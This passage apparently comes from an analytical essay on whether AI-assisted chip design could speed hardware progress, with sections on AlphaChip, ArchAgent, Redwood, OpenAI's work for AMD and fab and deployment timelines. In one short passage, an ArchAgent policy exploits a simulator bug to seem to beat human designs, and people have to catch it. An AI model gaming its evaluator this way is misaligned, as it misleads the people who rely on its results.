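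If Forethought is right that the current kind of chip technology has room for about two more orders of magnitude of improvement, fewer than seven doublings remain. In the first column of the table, chips would reach the three-month pace after four doublings, and the remaining improvement would take about five months. In the last column, they would never reach that pace, because they would hit the limit during the seventh doubling, when the doubling time is still four and a half months.

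Even this assumes that progress continues at full speed until it suddenly stops. Progress would more likely slow down on the way. The standard way to model such a slowdown, which Ord suggests using for accelerating growth too, is to multiply the growth rate by

1 − A/K

where K is the highest level the technology can reach. With K at 100 times today's level, the doubling time in the first case would bottom out at just under three months and then lengthen again. With λ at 0.5, it would never fall below about ten months.

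Physics allows chips' energy efficiency to improve by much more than two orders of magnitude. In 1961, the physicist Rolf Landauer showed that erasing one bit of information must release a minimum amount of heat, about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules at room temperature. An Nvidia H100 uses up to 700 watts to do about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second, or 7 × 10⁻¹³ joules per operation. That is more than 200 million times Landauer's minimum, but each operation erases many bits. If it erases a few hundred, chips could become about a million times as energy-efficient, or double in efficiency 20 times, before reaching the limit. Computers that avoid erasing information could in principle go further.

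Landauer's limit applies to energy, not price, and a chip near the limit might be very expensive to make. Getting near it would also require new kinds of devices to replace today's transistors. The past 24-month doublings came from repeatedly improving one basic technology, so they are a poor guide to how long AI researchers would need to invent its replacement.

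## What AI has so far done for chip design

The estimates of r for chips all come from research done by people. AI systems now do some of this kind of research, and companies and universities have begun to publish results. In most cases, AI has sped up one design step or slightly improved one part of a chip. In the most important case, OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its models had improved circuits in AMD's flagship graphics processor by up to 14%, which it described as roughly a year of progress in less than five months.

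### The stages of design

Chip design starts with the architecture, the choice of processing units, memories and the connections between them. Engineers then write register-transfer level (RTL) code, which describes what the circuits do at each tick of the chip's clock. Software converts the code into logic gates, and layout tools place the gates on the chip and wire them together. Throughout, verification engineers check that the circuits do what the specification requires. When the design passes every check, the company sends it for manufacture, a step called tape-out.

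Engineers repeat most of these stages many times, because a change that makes a circuit faster may also make it larger or increase its power use. They judge the result by its power, performance and area (PPA). The software they use is called electronic design automation (EDA), and Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens dominate the market.

| Stage | What AI does | What people still do |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Proposes mechanisms for single components and tests them in simulation | Decide what the chip is for, choose its overall structure and check that a proposed mechanism is practical |
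| Circuit code | Writes and rewrites blocks of RTL | Specify the blocks, set the targets and decide which changes to keep |
| Verification | Writes tests, sorts failures, traces their causes and suggests fixes | Decide what counts as correct and approve the design |
| Layout | Places blocks and searches for better tool settings | Set the constraints and goals |

Some of the gains are mundane. In Tom's Hardware's *AI is starting to out-design chip engineers in narrow areas*, the chip-design researcher Igor Markov gives the example of the metal grid that carries power across a chip. Engineers often describe the grid in ordinary English, and turning that description into a form a tool can use once took a couple of days. With AI it takes a couple of hours, although a person still has to check the result. Markov sees this as the latest step in design software's long history of automating work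 that people used to do.

### AlphaChip and its critics

AI has its longest record in layout. Google's AlphaChip decides where to put the large blocks of a chip, a task called floorplanning. It uses reinforcement learning, placing the blocks repeatedly and adjusting its choices according to a score for the finished arrangement, which rises with shorter wires and falls with crowding. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Azalia Mirhoseini, Anna Goldie and colleagues, *Nature*, 2021) reported that the method took under six hours to produce floorplans that matched or beat those of human engineers on power, performance and area.

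Other researchers disputed this. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues at the University of California San Diego rebuilt the method for *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023). In their tests, a commercial tool and simulated annealing, a search method from the 1980s, often did better. Markov made similar criticisms, and *Nature* added a note to the original paper telling readers that its performance claims were in question.

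Goldie, Mirhoseini and Jeff Dean replied for Google in *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024). AlphaChip is supposed to learn from earlier chips before it starts on a new one, and they pointed out that the San Diego group had skipped this step, used far less computing power and stopped the training too early. *Nature* published an addendum by the original authors in September 2024 and did not retract the paper.

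The reply gives good reasons why the San Diego version might have performed worse than Google's. It doesn't settle how AlphaChip compares with the best rival tools, because the strongest results concern Google's own chips, whose designs are secret. Placement software now routinely beats human designers, and the dispute is only about whether a program that learns beats older search programs. The answer matters little for how fast chips improve unless one kind of program is much better than the other.

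Google DeepMind said in 2024 that its AlphaChip system had helped lay out three generations of Google's AI chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Silicon is starting to design silicon*, but it has published little detail since. Synopsys sells DSO.ai, a tool that uses reinforcement learning to search for better design settings. The company has reported that more than 100 chips designed with the tool have reached tape-out, with power savings of up to 25% and productivity gains of more than threefold for some customers.

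By 2024, customers of Synopsys and Cadence had completed hundreds of designs with AI tools. Over the same period, the performance of AI chips kept doubling at about its usual pace. The tools may have stopped that pace from slowing, but they did not visibly raise it.

### ArchAgent and the search for new mechanisms

Layout tools improve a design that someone else has made. In *ArchAgent*, Gupta, Jain and colleagues (2026) at the University of California, Berkeley, Google and Google DeepMind tried to automate an earlier stage. Their system designs replacement policies for caches, the small, fast memories next to a processor. A replacement policy decides which data to remove when a cache is full. A good policy keeps the data the processor will soon need again, so the processor spends less time waiting.

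ArchAgent uses language models to write new policies as short programs. A simulator runs recorded workloads with each policy, and the system measures how many instructions the processor completes per clock cycle. The best policies then serve as examples for the next round.

On a set of workloads from Google's data centres, the best earlier policy was 2.9% faster than a simple standard policy. In two days, ArchAgent found one that was 8.2% faster than the standard. But researchers had done little work on these workloads. ArchAgent started from the best available policy for an older benchmark, which was 9.5% slower than the standard on Google's workloads.

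Progress was much slower on that older benchmark, SPEC 2006, which researchers have long used to compare cache policies. ArchAgent needed 18 days to beat the best existing policy by 0.9%. Gupta and colleagues asked the developers of earlier policies how long their work had taken, and concluded that ArchAgent was three to five times as fast. Doubling performance would take 77 improvements of 0.9%, and cache policies can't be improved that many times, because existing ones already achieve about 90% of the best possible hit rate.

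One of ArchAgent's policies exploited an error in the simulator and appeared to beat the best human design by 3% to 4%. The simulator lost any data that skipped the cache on its way to memory, and didn't count the time needed to store it. It didn't check whether programs still gave the right answers, so people had to find the problem. They also had to check by hand that the winning policies would be practical in hardware.

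*ArchAgent v2* (Gonzalez, Gupta and colleagues, August 2026) took on the harder problem of designing three prefetchers that work together, one for each level of cache. Prefetchers guess which data a processor will need and load it in advance. The system followed the rules of a design contest held that year. After two months and more than 12,000 candidate designs, its best design beat the human winner's by 0.3% overall. The lead was larger on single-core processors with slow memory, where the system's design gained 4.6% over the starting design and the human winner's gained 2.6%.

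Gains were small on multi-core processors because testing took too long. Evaluating one change could take 12 hours or more even for a single core. Trammell argues that extra researchers can't remove this kind of wait. Faster simulators would help, as would faster chips to run them on.

Sagar Karandikar, who worked on both versions, told Tom's Hardware that the project still needed "a lot of human guidance". People came up with the broader ideas and steered the language model, which worked out the details.

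### A working design in two weeks

Redwood is the most ambitious attempt to have AI design a whole chip. In August 2026, Architect Labs said that two human architects had written the specification for a small AI chip and that its software had done the rest, including the RTL, the verification and the programs that run on the chip. According to the Russian news report *ИИ сам спроектировал чип для ИИ*, this took less than two weeks. When the engineers changed the specification, a new version was running within 48 hours.

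Redwood so far runs only on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits engineers can rearrange after manufacture. FPGAs are useful for testing a design but are much slower than chips made for one purpose. Running a small language model, Redwood produced 12.1 tokens per second, compared with 28 for Nvidia's Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer for robots and similar devices.

Architect Labs calculates that on an 8-nanometre Samsung process Redwood would produce 49 tokens a second, 1.75 times as many as the Jetson, while using about half the power. That would make it 3.4 times as energy-efficient. The projected speed is equivalent to running the FPGA version about four times as fast, at a clock speed of about one gigahertz. Nobody can confirm these figures until the company has finished the physical design and a factory has made the chip. Architect Labs says it is preparing a version for manufacture by TSMC.

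The two-week figure is still striking because it covers several stages that normally involve separate teams. It doesn't cover layout for manufacture, and a small chip that runs one kind of program is far simpler than a data-centre GPU. All the evidence also comes from the company.

Architect Labs also ran a language model on Redwood to look for improvements to Redwood's operations. The model found a few, and the company calls this an early form of recursive self-improvement. To produce the kind of feedback Solomonoff and Yudkowsky imagined, each round of improvements would have to speed up the search for the next.

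### Commercial tools and verification

Verification suits AI because so much of the work is repetitive. AMD's *How Agentic AI Is Reshaping Chip Design* (2026), by Alex Starr, who leads an applied AI team there, describes test campaigns with millions of simulations and thousands of failures. Engineers used to sort most of the failures by hand. AI systems can now group similar ones and help find their causes. Starr says that AMD's usual checks still apply to anything AI produces, and that the company is still at an early stage in using it.

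In July 2026, Synopsys (2026) announced a system, developed with Microsoft, that finds and fixes design errors without supervision. In early evaluations, it shortened a round of debugging by 25% to 40%. AMD used the system but, according to the announcement, was still "evaluating" such tools for its next products. If debugging took half of a two-year design project, a 40% cut would save almost five months.

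The previous day, Synopsys (2026) had made a much larger claim for another system, built with Nvidia's technology. It said the system could produce verified RTL up to 50 times as fast and test 20% more of the design. Synopsys demonstrated the system at a trade conference, and customers can infer little from a maximum speedup about what to expect on a large chip.

Some start-ups promise more. Goldie and Mirhoseini founded Ricursive Intelligence to automate chip design and use the improved chips to build better AI. Cognichip has said that its AI could halve development time and cut costs by three-quarters. These are claims about what the tools will do, not measured results from finished chips. AMD's *Becoming a 10x Productivity Engineer* sets a target of a tenfold increase in engineering productivity over time.

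On 30 September 2026, OpenAI and Synopsys agreed to train a model called GPT-Synopsys to use Synopsys's tools as an expert engineer would. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design*, engineers would set a goal, such as lower power use, and the model would run the tools, read the results and try again. Synopsys's software would do the calculations and checks. The companies will share the revenue but gave no price or release date.

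### OpenAI's work on Jalapeño

OpenAI's chip, Jalapeño, is better evidence than most of these announcements because it has been manufactured. OpenAI developed it with the chip company Broadcom to run trained AI models. Engineers began using OpenAI's o3-mini model on the design in early 2025, mainly to improve the circuits that do arithmetic.

The models tried different ways of building each circuit and of dividing calculations between clock cycles. This let some circuits share hardware and reduced the need to store intermediate results. One redesigned multiplier took up about 15% less area and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. A redesigned adder was also about 15% smaller and still took two cycles.

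OpenAI's team estimates that changes proposed by its models reduced the area of the logic cells by about 13% in the vector unit, which applies one operation to many numbers at once, and by 10% in the matrix unit, which does most of the multiplication. Tests on the manufactured chips confirmed that the new circuits work.

At the Hot Chips conference earlier in the year, OpenAI also put the saving in the matrix unit at 10%, but it gave a different figure, 8%, for the vector unit, which it called the SIMD unit. The two vector-unit figures may refer to different versions or different ways of measuring. OpenAI also reported improvements over human designs of 56% for one kind of multiplier, 21% for a circuit that multiplies and adds short numbers, and 10% for one that keeps running totals. A large gain in one circuit is a smaller gain for the whole unit, and smaller still for the whole chip.

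If a unit needs 13% less area, designers can fit 15% more copies of it into the same space. That would raise the chip's peak performance by up to 15% if the whole chip consisted of such units. But much of a real chip is memory and wiring, and extra arithmetic units don't help when they are waiting for data.

OpenAI also says that AI helped take Jalapeño from initial design to tape-out in nine months. Nobody designed the same chip without AI, so there is no way to tell how much of the speed came from the models, Broadcom's experience, or the chip's narrow purpose.

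### AMD's flagship chips

OpenAI worked with AMD on chips that a large, experienced team had already optimised. Its model rewrote the RTL for parts of AMD's flagship GPU, including circuits that calculate, move data and control other circuits. Synopsys's tools then checked that each new version behaved exactly like the old one, and estimated its power, performance and area (PPA). OpenAI reports PPA improvements of up to 14% over AMD's designs. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip it recently sent for manufacture, and added others to the files for future products.

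The gains on AMD's next flagship CPU were smaller. OpenAI reports single-digit percentage gains in several important blocks and says AMD verified them.

The 14% figure is hard to interpret. PPA combines power, performance and area, and OpenAI doesn't say which of these improved, or by how much. OpenAI gives the figure as "up to" 14%, so most of the gains were presumably smaller. The figure also describes AMD's GPU circuits, not how fast a finished GPU will run an AI model. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, OpenAI did not disclose which models it had used.

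AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, praised the work in a post quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Why Is AMD Stock Rising Overnight?*. She wrote that she was proud of "these fantastic results" but gave no figures. AMD's decision to send some of the changes for manufacture is stronger evidence, because an error in a finished chip can be very expensive.

AMD and OpenAI both benefit from good news about their partnership. In 2025, AMD gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares in stages that depend partly on AMD's share price (OpenAI, 2025). OpenAI will also soon be selling a chip-design model. An independent measurement would be better evidence than either company's account, though these interests don't make the results false.

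### Tests on two small processors

To see how quickly its models were improving at chip design, OpenAI tested five of them on two simple open-source processors, PicoRV32 and Ibex. Each model got a processor's RTL and had to make the processor complete more instructions per second. A design scored zero if it gave wrong answers or took up more than 16 times the original area. Otherwise, OpenAI multiplied the instructions completed per cycle by the estimated clock speed. The best design found for each processor scored 1, and the others scored a fraction of that.

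Newer models generally did better. When each could use about 112,000 tokens per attempt, GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average score on both processors, and GPT-6.1 Sol beat the older GPT-5.6 Sol. All five models scored higher when they designed a processor from written requirements than when they improved existing code.

OpenAI suggests a simpler explanation for that last result than progress in architecture. The written requirements let the models leave out features of the original processors, such as some instructions and performance counters, that take up space and do little for speed on the test programs. The area limit was also so loose that a processor 15 times as large and twice as fast would have done well in the test, though few companies would want to make it. OpenAI says that a tighter limit and more realistic timing checks would make the test more like real chip design.

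### What a 14% gain means for doubling times

The doubling-time formula also gives the number of 14% gains in a doubling:

number of gains needed = ln 2 / ln 1.14 ≈ 5.3

If AI could produce a 14% improvement every five months, PPA would double after about 5.3 improvements, or in about 26 months. At one such improvement a year, the pace OpenAI's comparison implies for progress without AI, doubling would take more than five years. The table shows doubling times under some other assumptions.

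| Assumed gains | Time to double |
|---|---|
| 14% once a year | 5.3 years |
| 7% every five months | 4.3 years |
| 14% every five months | 26 months |
| 14% every 17 days | 3 months |
| 14% at first, then half as much each time | never (total gain about 31%) |

The "year of progress" is therefore much less than a year of Moore's law. A quantity that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year, and at that pace a 14% gain takes four and a half months. OpenAI seems to mean a year of the gains AMD's engineers would normally make by refining the same circuits, which is only one source of progress in chips.

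Suppose that overall chip performance doubles every two years and that refining circuits contributes 14% a year to this. If AI delivered that 14% every five months instead, and nothing else changed, the doubling time would fall to about 16 months. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the result as an "additional" year of progress, which could mean that AI's gains come on top of what AMD's engineers would have achieved anyway. In that case, the doubling time would fall to about 13 months. Both figures rely on the generous assumption that a gain in PPA improves the whole chip's performance by the same percentage.

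They also assume that the gains can continue. OpenAI expects to find more but has so far reported one round of improvements. Rewriting a circuit without changing what it does can remove waste, but each round leaves less to remove. ArchAgent's results on SPEC 2006 suggest how small the gains can become once people have worked on a problem for years. But AI models are improving quickly, and each new one may find savings the last one missed. A second and third round on the same AMD circuits would show which effect is stronger.

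### Progress that better circuits can't supply

Several sources of chip progress don't depend on circuit design. One is the process node, the generation of manufacturing technology that determines how small the transistors are. Rewriting RTL makes better use of the transistors a factory can already print but doesn't shrink them. *Computer Architecture's AlphaZero Moment* (Sankaralingam, 2026) reports that companies used to move to a new node every 18 to 24 months and now take three to four years. The move from 5-nanometre to 3-nanometre technology increased transistor density less than 1.5-fold. At that rate, density would take more than five years to double.

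Memory also matters, as does packaging, which joins several pieces of silicon into one product and connects them to memory. In another announcement, Synopsys (2026) quotes AMD's Mark Papermaster as saying that further gains in computing performance depend on silicon, packaging, memory and the architecture of the whole system. Synopsys's tools helped AMD design these together for its MI400 series, so AI tools could speed up packaging work too. But OpenAI's figures are for logic circuits, which were already improving faster than memory.

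Changes to chip architecture could bring much larger gains than refining circuits. Sankaralingam, who works at Nvidia, gives an example that the whole industry missed for years. A language model first reads the user's text, which takes a lot of calculation, and then writes its answer, which mostly involves waiting for memory. Companies ran both steps on the same kind of chip, but using a different kind for each could raise output by a factor of 1.8 to 2.5. Matching this would take between four and seven successive gains of 14%.

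Sankaralingam thinks AI could find such opportunities much sooner, because human teams seriously consider only 50 to 100 designs per generation. In 165 trials, AI received a problem from a published paper with the solution removed, and it proposed a workable mechanism 95% of the time. About a third of its answers matched the published solution. However, some of those papers may have been in the models' training data, and people had already identified the problems. Sankaralingam considers finding the right problem the scarce skill in architecture. His proposed system would look for problems in data from chips already in use, and he predicts that architecture research without AI will be obsolete by 2028.

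If he is right, a few architectural ideas could bring more progress than years of shrinking circuits. But so far, people have chosen the architecture of every AI-assisted chip that has reached a factory, including Jalapeño. A better architecture would also take months to manufacture, like any other design.

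## How long making and deploying a new chip takes

A better chip can't speed up AI research until it is running in a data centre. Nvidia's latest AI platform, Vera Rubin, took more than a year to get from first tape-out to that point. Some of the technology behind a chip takes far longer to improve. TSMC needs five to seven years to bring a new process node into full production, and extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography took more than thirty years from the first laboratory images to mass production. How far AI could shorten chip doubling times depends on how much of each chip's gain comes from these slower technologies.

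### From tape-out to data centre

Vera Rubin combines the Rubin GPU, the Vera general-purpose processor and several networking chips. After tape-out, the manufacturer turns each design into photomasks, patterned plates for printing the circuit onto silicon layer by layer. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's Rubin GPU and Vera CPU taped out* (2025), masks for the newest processes often cost tens of millions of dollars, so companies check a design thoroughly before ordering them.

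Machines build the chips on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon, by adding, printing and etching one layer after another. AnandTech's *TSMC Roadmap Update* put the number of steps for 3-nanometre chips at well over 1,000. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a wafer spent about three months in the factory on TSMC's 5-nanometre process and much longer on the 3-nanometre process, which Rubin uses. *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a typical time of 120 days for 2-nanometre chips.

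Engineers then test the first chips. If they find no serious errors, a complex chip can enter production in 9 to 12 months, according to Tom's Hardware, although a platform takes longer because all its chips have to work together. If an error requires new masks, the chip has to be manufactured again. This respin adds months, and most projects need at least one. Only 5% of the chip designers in Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reported that their first silicon worked, compared with 14.4% in 2024. Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets* gives a historical rate of around 30%, but Siemens changed how it recruited participants in 2024, so the decline from 30% is less certain.

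Nvidia may have sent Rubin's design to the factory twice. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Reportedly Denies Rubin Delay as AMD MI450 Spurs Redesign Speculation* (2025) relayed Fubon Research's claim that Nvidia was redesigning the chip to compete with AMD and would tape it out again in the autumn. Nvidia denied any delay. Another TrendForce report (2025) put trial production in October 2025 and mass production in the second quarter of 2026, and Nvidia kept close to those dates.

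A working processor is only one part of the product. Each Rubin GPU needs 288 gigabytes of HBM4, a fast memory made of stacked chips, according to eeNews Europe. A packaging plant joins the memory to the processor, and server makers fit the packages into racks with cooling and power supplies. In March, DIGITIMES (2026) still listed memory, cooling and software among the hurdles to volume production. NVIDIA (2026) says the platform's supply chain includes more than 350 factories in 30 countries.

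Installation was the quickest step. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026) reports that large cloud companies got Rubin systems working in about a month, half the time they needed for the previous platform, Grace Blackwell.

| Milestone for Rubin | Date | Months after first tape-out | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| First tape-out | June 2025 | 0 | TrendForce |
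| Masks ready and chips in the factory | late August 2025 | 2 | Tom's Hardware |
| Trial production (planned date) | October 2025 | 4 | TrendForce |
| First samples for customers | late February 2026 | 8 | DIGITIMES |
| Start of the ramp to full production | end of May 2026 | 11 | NVIDIA |
| First production shipments | August to October 2026 | 14–16 | Tom's Hardware |
| Systems at work in data centres | about a month after delivery | 15–17 | Tom's Hardware |

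### Shortages of packaging, memory and wafers

Making enough chips is a separate problem from making the first ones. In TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), chief executive C.C. Wei said packaging capacity was so tight that it limited his customers' growth. He welcomed a rival packaging technology because it would let TSMC sell more wafers. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reported that demand for TSMC's own packaging was still strong in October.

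Memory is scarce enough that Nvidia is buying it years ahead. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, according to Tom's Hardware, and Nvidia attributed the latest part of the rise mainly to multi-year memory contracts. About $118 billion of the total is for early 2028 onwards, when Nvidia's 2029 financial year begins.

Electricity could become the next limit. On the July call, an analyst asked Wei whether chips might have to wait for data centres to get power. Wei said TSMC checks its customers' sites, buildings and racks to make sure its chips don't sit in storage. In April, the same analyst had said TSMC's customers still called wafers their biggest constraint. This suggests manufacturing was limiting AI computing more than power was, though local opposition to data centres could change that.

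A wafer shortage makes better chip design more valuable. If TSMC can't supply more wafers, a design that gets twice the work from each wafer is one of the few ways to get more computing power. But a better design doesn't help a customer who has no memory to attach to the chip.

### New processes, new machines and new fabs

TSMC began mass production on its 2-nanometre process, N2, at the end of 2025. It plans to begin on its next major process, A14, in 2028, and two refinements, A13 and A12, should follow in 2029. Wei said that developing a process like A14, building the capacity for it and raising output now takes five to seven years. Customers start working with TSMC at least two to three years before production, according to SemiWiki. TSMC expects A14 to run 10% to 15% faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25% to 30% less power at the same speed, and to fit close to 20% more circuitry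 into the same area.

Some new processes depend on new lithography machines, which print the circuit patterns. The smallest feature a machine can print in one exposure is

smallest feature = k × λ / NA

where λ is the wavelength of the light, NA (the numerical aperture) measures how wide a cone of light the optics can focus, and k depends on the rest of the process. EUV lithography cut the wavelength from 193 nanometres to 13.5. The Japanese researcher Hiroo Kinoshita presented the first EUV images in 1986, ASML delivered prototypes to research centres twenty years later, and Samsung and TSMC started selling chips made with EUV in 2018 and 2019.

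High-NA EUV uses the same wavelength as earlier EUV machines but raises the numerical aperture from 0.33 to 0.55. In principle, features can be 40% smaller, so about 2.8 times as many, or (0.55/0.33)², fit into the same area. ASML bought a stake in the optics maker Zeiss SMT in 2016 to help develop the technology, and shipped the first machine to Intel at the end of 2023. Even this improvement to an existing technology took about seven years, not counting the time chipmakers need to learn to use the machine.

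A new fab takes two to three years to build and another one or two to reach full output, Wei said in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). He was answering a question about possible new competitors, so he had a reason to stress the difficulty, but TSMC's plans fit his figures. By April 2026 it had finished the building for its second Arizona fab but expected volume production only in the second half of 2027. Installing and adjusting the machines therefore takes more than a year after the building is ready.

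TSMC has tried to go faster because demand far exceeds supply. It raised its 2026 investment budget from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion and asked equipment makers to deliver early. It is also converting 5-nanometre machines to 3-nanometre work, which avoids the wait for a new building. For N2, it planned to start production at five facilities in the first year, an unprecedented number according to Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap*. These measures mostly add capacity in parallel, but each new fab still takes years.

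### How cycle length and gain set the doubling time

Two numbers determine how fast a series of products improves. One is the time L between releases, and the other is the factor g by which each release improves on the last:

doubling time = L / log₂ g

The logarithm is the number of doublings per release. A company that triples performance every 12 months has a doubling time of 12/1.58 = 7.6 months. A company that adds 30% every 6 months has a doubling time of 6/0.38, or about 16 months, even though it releases chips twice as often.

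| Cycle | Length | Gain | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grace Blackwell to Vera Rubin, Nvidia's figure for AI agents | 2 years | 10× | 7 months |
| The same step with Epoch AI's expected gain | 2 years | 2.2× | 21 months |
| High-NA EUV, features per area | 7 years | 2.8× | 5 years |
| N2 to A14, work per unit of energy | 3 years | 1.33–1.43× | 6–7 years |
| N2 to A14, density | 3 years | 1.2× | 11 years |

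The two-year and three-year intervals are approximate. Nvidia's tenfold figure is a company claim about the output of large installations running AI agents, and much of such a gain can come from memory, networking and software. Epoch AI's figure of 2.2 comes from its index for similar work and gives a doubling time three times as long as Nvidia's. No plausible reading of TSMC's plans for A14 gives a doubling in under five years.

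L in the formula is the time between chip releases, which can be much shorter than the time it takes to get one chip from design to data centre. Companies start work on each chip before finishing the last, so they can release a new one every year even if each takes two years.

This overlap does less to speed up feedback. AI researchers running on Rubin chips cannot contribute to a design that Nvidia taped out before the Rubin chips arrived. If design takes nine months, as OpenAI reported for Jalapeño, and manufacture and installation take 15, research sped up by one chip first contributes to another installed chip two years later. New designs could come out every few months in the meantime, but research done on that chip would not have contributed to them.

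### What faster research could shorten

Design is the easiest part to speed up, and AI-assisted design is already producing gains. Speeding up design checks is especially promising because they take roughly half of a project's time, according to Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026).

Better checking would also reduce the number of failed trials. If each trial takes four months in the fab, a chip that needs three trials spends a year there. Getting it right the first time would save eight months without speeding up the fab. Nvidia already simulates its designs on its own supercomputers for this reason. There is plenty to gain, since 95% of respondents reported that their first silicon failed. But first-time success fell sharply between 2024 and 2026, just as AI tools were spreading. Siemens does not identify a cause but points to the growing complexity of chips, whose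 faults now also involve firmware, security and power. So far, AI tools have not offset that complexity.

Simulation could save even more time in developing a process, where engineers now learn by making test wafers. Suppose development takes four years, with 12 rounds of wafers made in sequence and each round taking four months. If simulation made eight of those rounds unnecessary, development would take 16 months. But the simulation would have to predict how materials behave at the scale of a few atoms, and engineers would need real wafers to check its predictions.

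A wafer spends most of its time in the fab waiting for machines, according to EmbeddedRelated. SemiAnalysis estimated that ten EUV machines could handle about 15,000 3-nanometre wafers a month, each exposed 30 to 35 times. That works out at about half an hour of EUV time per wafer, out of more than three months in the factory. The other thousand steps take time too, but better scheduling could shorten the waits.

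The waiting has an economic purpose, because it keeps very expensive machines busy. In the simplest model of a queue, the total time at a machine is

time = processing time / (1 − u)

where u is the share of the time that the machine is in use. At 90% use, a wafer spends ten times its processing time at the machine, and at 80% only five times. A fab could therefore halve the delay by giving up a ninth of its output. Real fabs are more complicated, but during a shortage few customers would want fewer chips in exchange for faster ones. AI could improve this trade-off with better scheduling, but could not remove it.

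Shortening the cycle below a certain point requires new physical methods. Rapidus, a new Japanese chipmaker, handles wafers one at a time in every step, including those where other fabs process them in batches. It claims this will cut the time for 2-nanometre wafers from 120 days to 50, and to 15 for urgent orders. Van Gerven reports that Rapidus plans mass production for 2027, so nobody yet knows whether it can sustain these speeds at high volume. AI might find more methods like this, but someone would have to build and test the equipment first, and faster thinking alone would not shorten the time concrete takes to set or a chemical reaction on a wafer takes to finish.

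Suppose all of this goes well. AI designs a chip in a month, the masks take two months as they did for Rubin, and the wafers take Rapidus's 50 days. The chip works first time, and packaging and installation take a month each. The whole trip lasts about six and a half months. To double performance every three months, each trip would have to improve the chip by a factor of

2^(6.6/3) ≈ 4.6

using the same manufacturing process. At today's 120 days for wafers, the factor would be about eight. The gains that OpenAI reported from redesigning AMD's circuits were at most 14%.

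### Why the installed stock lags behind

AI researchers run on all the chips a company owns, including the old ones. Nvidia called Rubin its fastest product launch ever, and it brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of production shipments. That was less than a fifth of the $107.6 billion Nvidia's data-centre business took in that quarter, and the older chips already in data centres kept running.

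New manufacturing processes spread even more slowly. The 2-nanometre process provided 8% of TSMC's sales in the third quarter of 2026, almost a year after mass production began, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high*. The 3-nanometre process, which dates from 2022, provided 33%, but one quarter earlier it still provided a smaller share than the 5-nanometre process. These figures include chips for phones and other products, so they only roughly indicate how fast new processes spread in AI chips.

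A simple model shows how far the average chip falls behind. Suppose the number of chips made each year doubles a times a year, the performance of the newest chip doubles b times a year, and nobody throws chips away. In the long run,

average performance / newest performance = a / (a + b)

If the number of chips doubles every year and their performance every two years, a is 1 and b is 0.5, so the average chip is two-thirds as good as the newest. If performance started doubling every three months, b would be 4 and the average chip would eventually be a fifth as good as the newest.

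While that gap widened, the stock would improve more slowly than new chips. Afterwards, both would improve at the same rate. In this example, the stock would by then have fallen another 1.7 doublings behind, or about five months at the new pace. Old chips would therefore delay an acceleration but not prevent it. The delay would be longer if production grew more slowly, and shorter if companies scrapped old chips to free up electricity for new ones.

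### Whether the slow parts matter

Forethought counts the delay for new chip technology in months. One objection is that better lithography can require new fabs, and so takes years.

Forethought replies that slow parts need not hold back the rest if they contribute little of the progress. This argument works well for basic materials research but less well for lithography, because Forethought counts ASML's research among the larger sources of progress. Forethought also replies that AI would shorten the long delays as it improved. That applies to lithography too, but it is a forecast.

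Nvidia's behaviour somewhat supports the view that design matters most. According to Design & Reuse, Nvidia chose the 3-nanometre process for Rubin even though TSMC was due to start 2-nanometre production before Rubin shipped, and it was in no hurry to switch. If Nvidia depended on the newest process for most of its gains, it would probably have moved sooner, unless it could not get enough wafers.

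The contribution of design is harder to quantify. Blackwell uses a version of TSMC's 5-nanometre technology, so Rubin also gained from the move to 3 nanometres. TechInsights' *Fewer Find 3nm Worth the Wait* gives the increase in logic density from that move as 1.6-fold, compared with the usual doubling, and the increase for memory on the chip as less than 1.3-fold. If performance rose by the same 1.6-fold, then on a logarithmic scale the new process would account for a fifth of Nvidia's claimed tenfold gain, but 60% of a 2.2-fold gain. AI could then speed up most of the progress without waiting for a new process if the tenfold figure is right, but less than half if the 2.2-fold figure is right.

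The previous generation is a cleaner comparison, because the H100 and its Blackwell successor use closely related versions of the same process. Blackwell performs about 2.3 times as many 16-bit operations per second, but it has two pieces of silicon, each about as large as the H100's. The gain per piece was only about 15%. The rest came from using more silicon, which takes more of the scarce supply of wafers and packaging. Faster memory and faster links between chips brought a much larger gain for running AI agents, but not all of it came from design, because memory makers have their own slow cycles of new processes and factories.

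Nvidia or an independent laboratory could settle much of this by running the same AI tasks on several generations of chips and separating the effects of circuit design, process, memory and packaging. If design kept bringing several-fold gains on an unchanged process, the years spent on lithography and fabs would matter much less. Other useful evidence would be whether chips designed with AI need fewer respins, and whether TSMC can bring the process after A14 into production in less than five years.

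## How many doublings pass while institutions act

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. It gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose AI models, the kind behind ChatGPT, 64 months later, in August 2026. A chip now takes about two years to get from design to data centre, so a chip company could have completed that process more than two and a half times in those 64 months. In recent cases, governance lags have ranged from under three months to more than seven years.

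### The EU AI Act and two state laws

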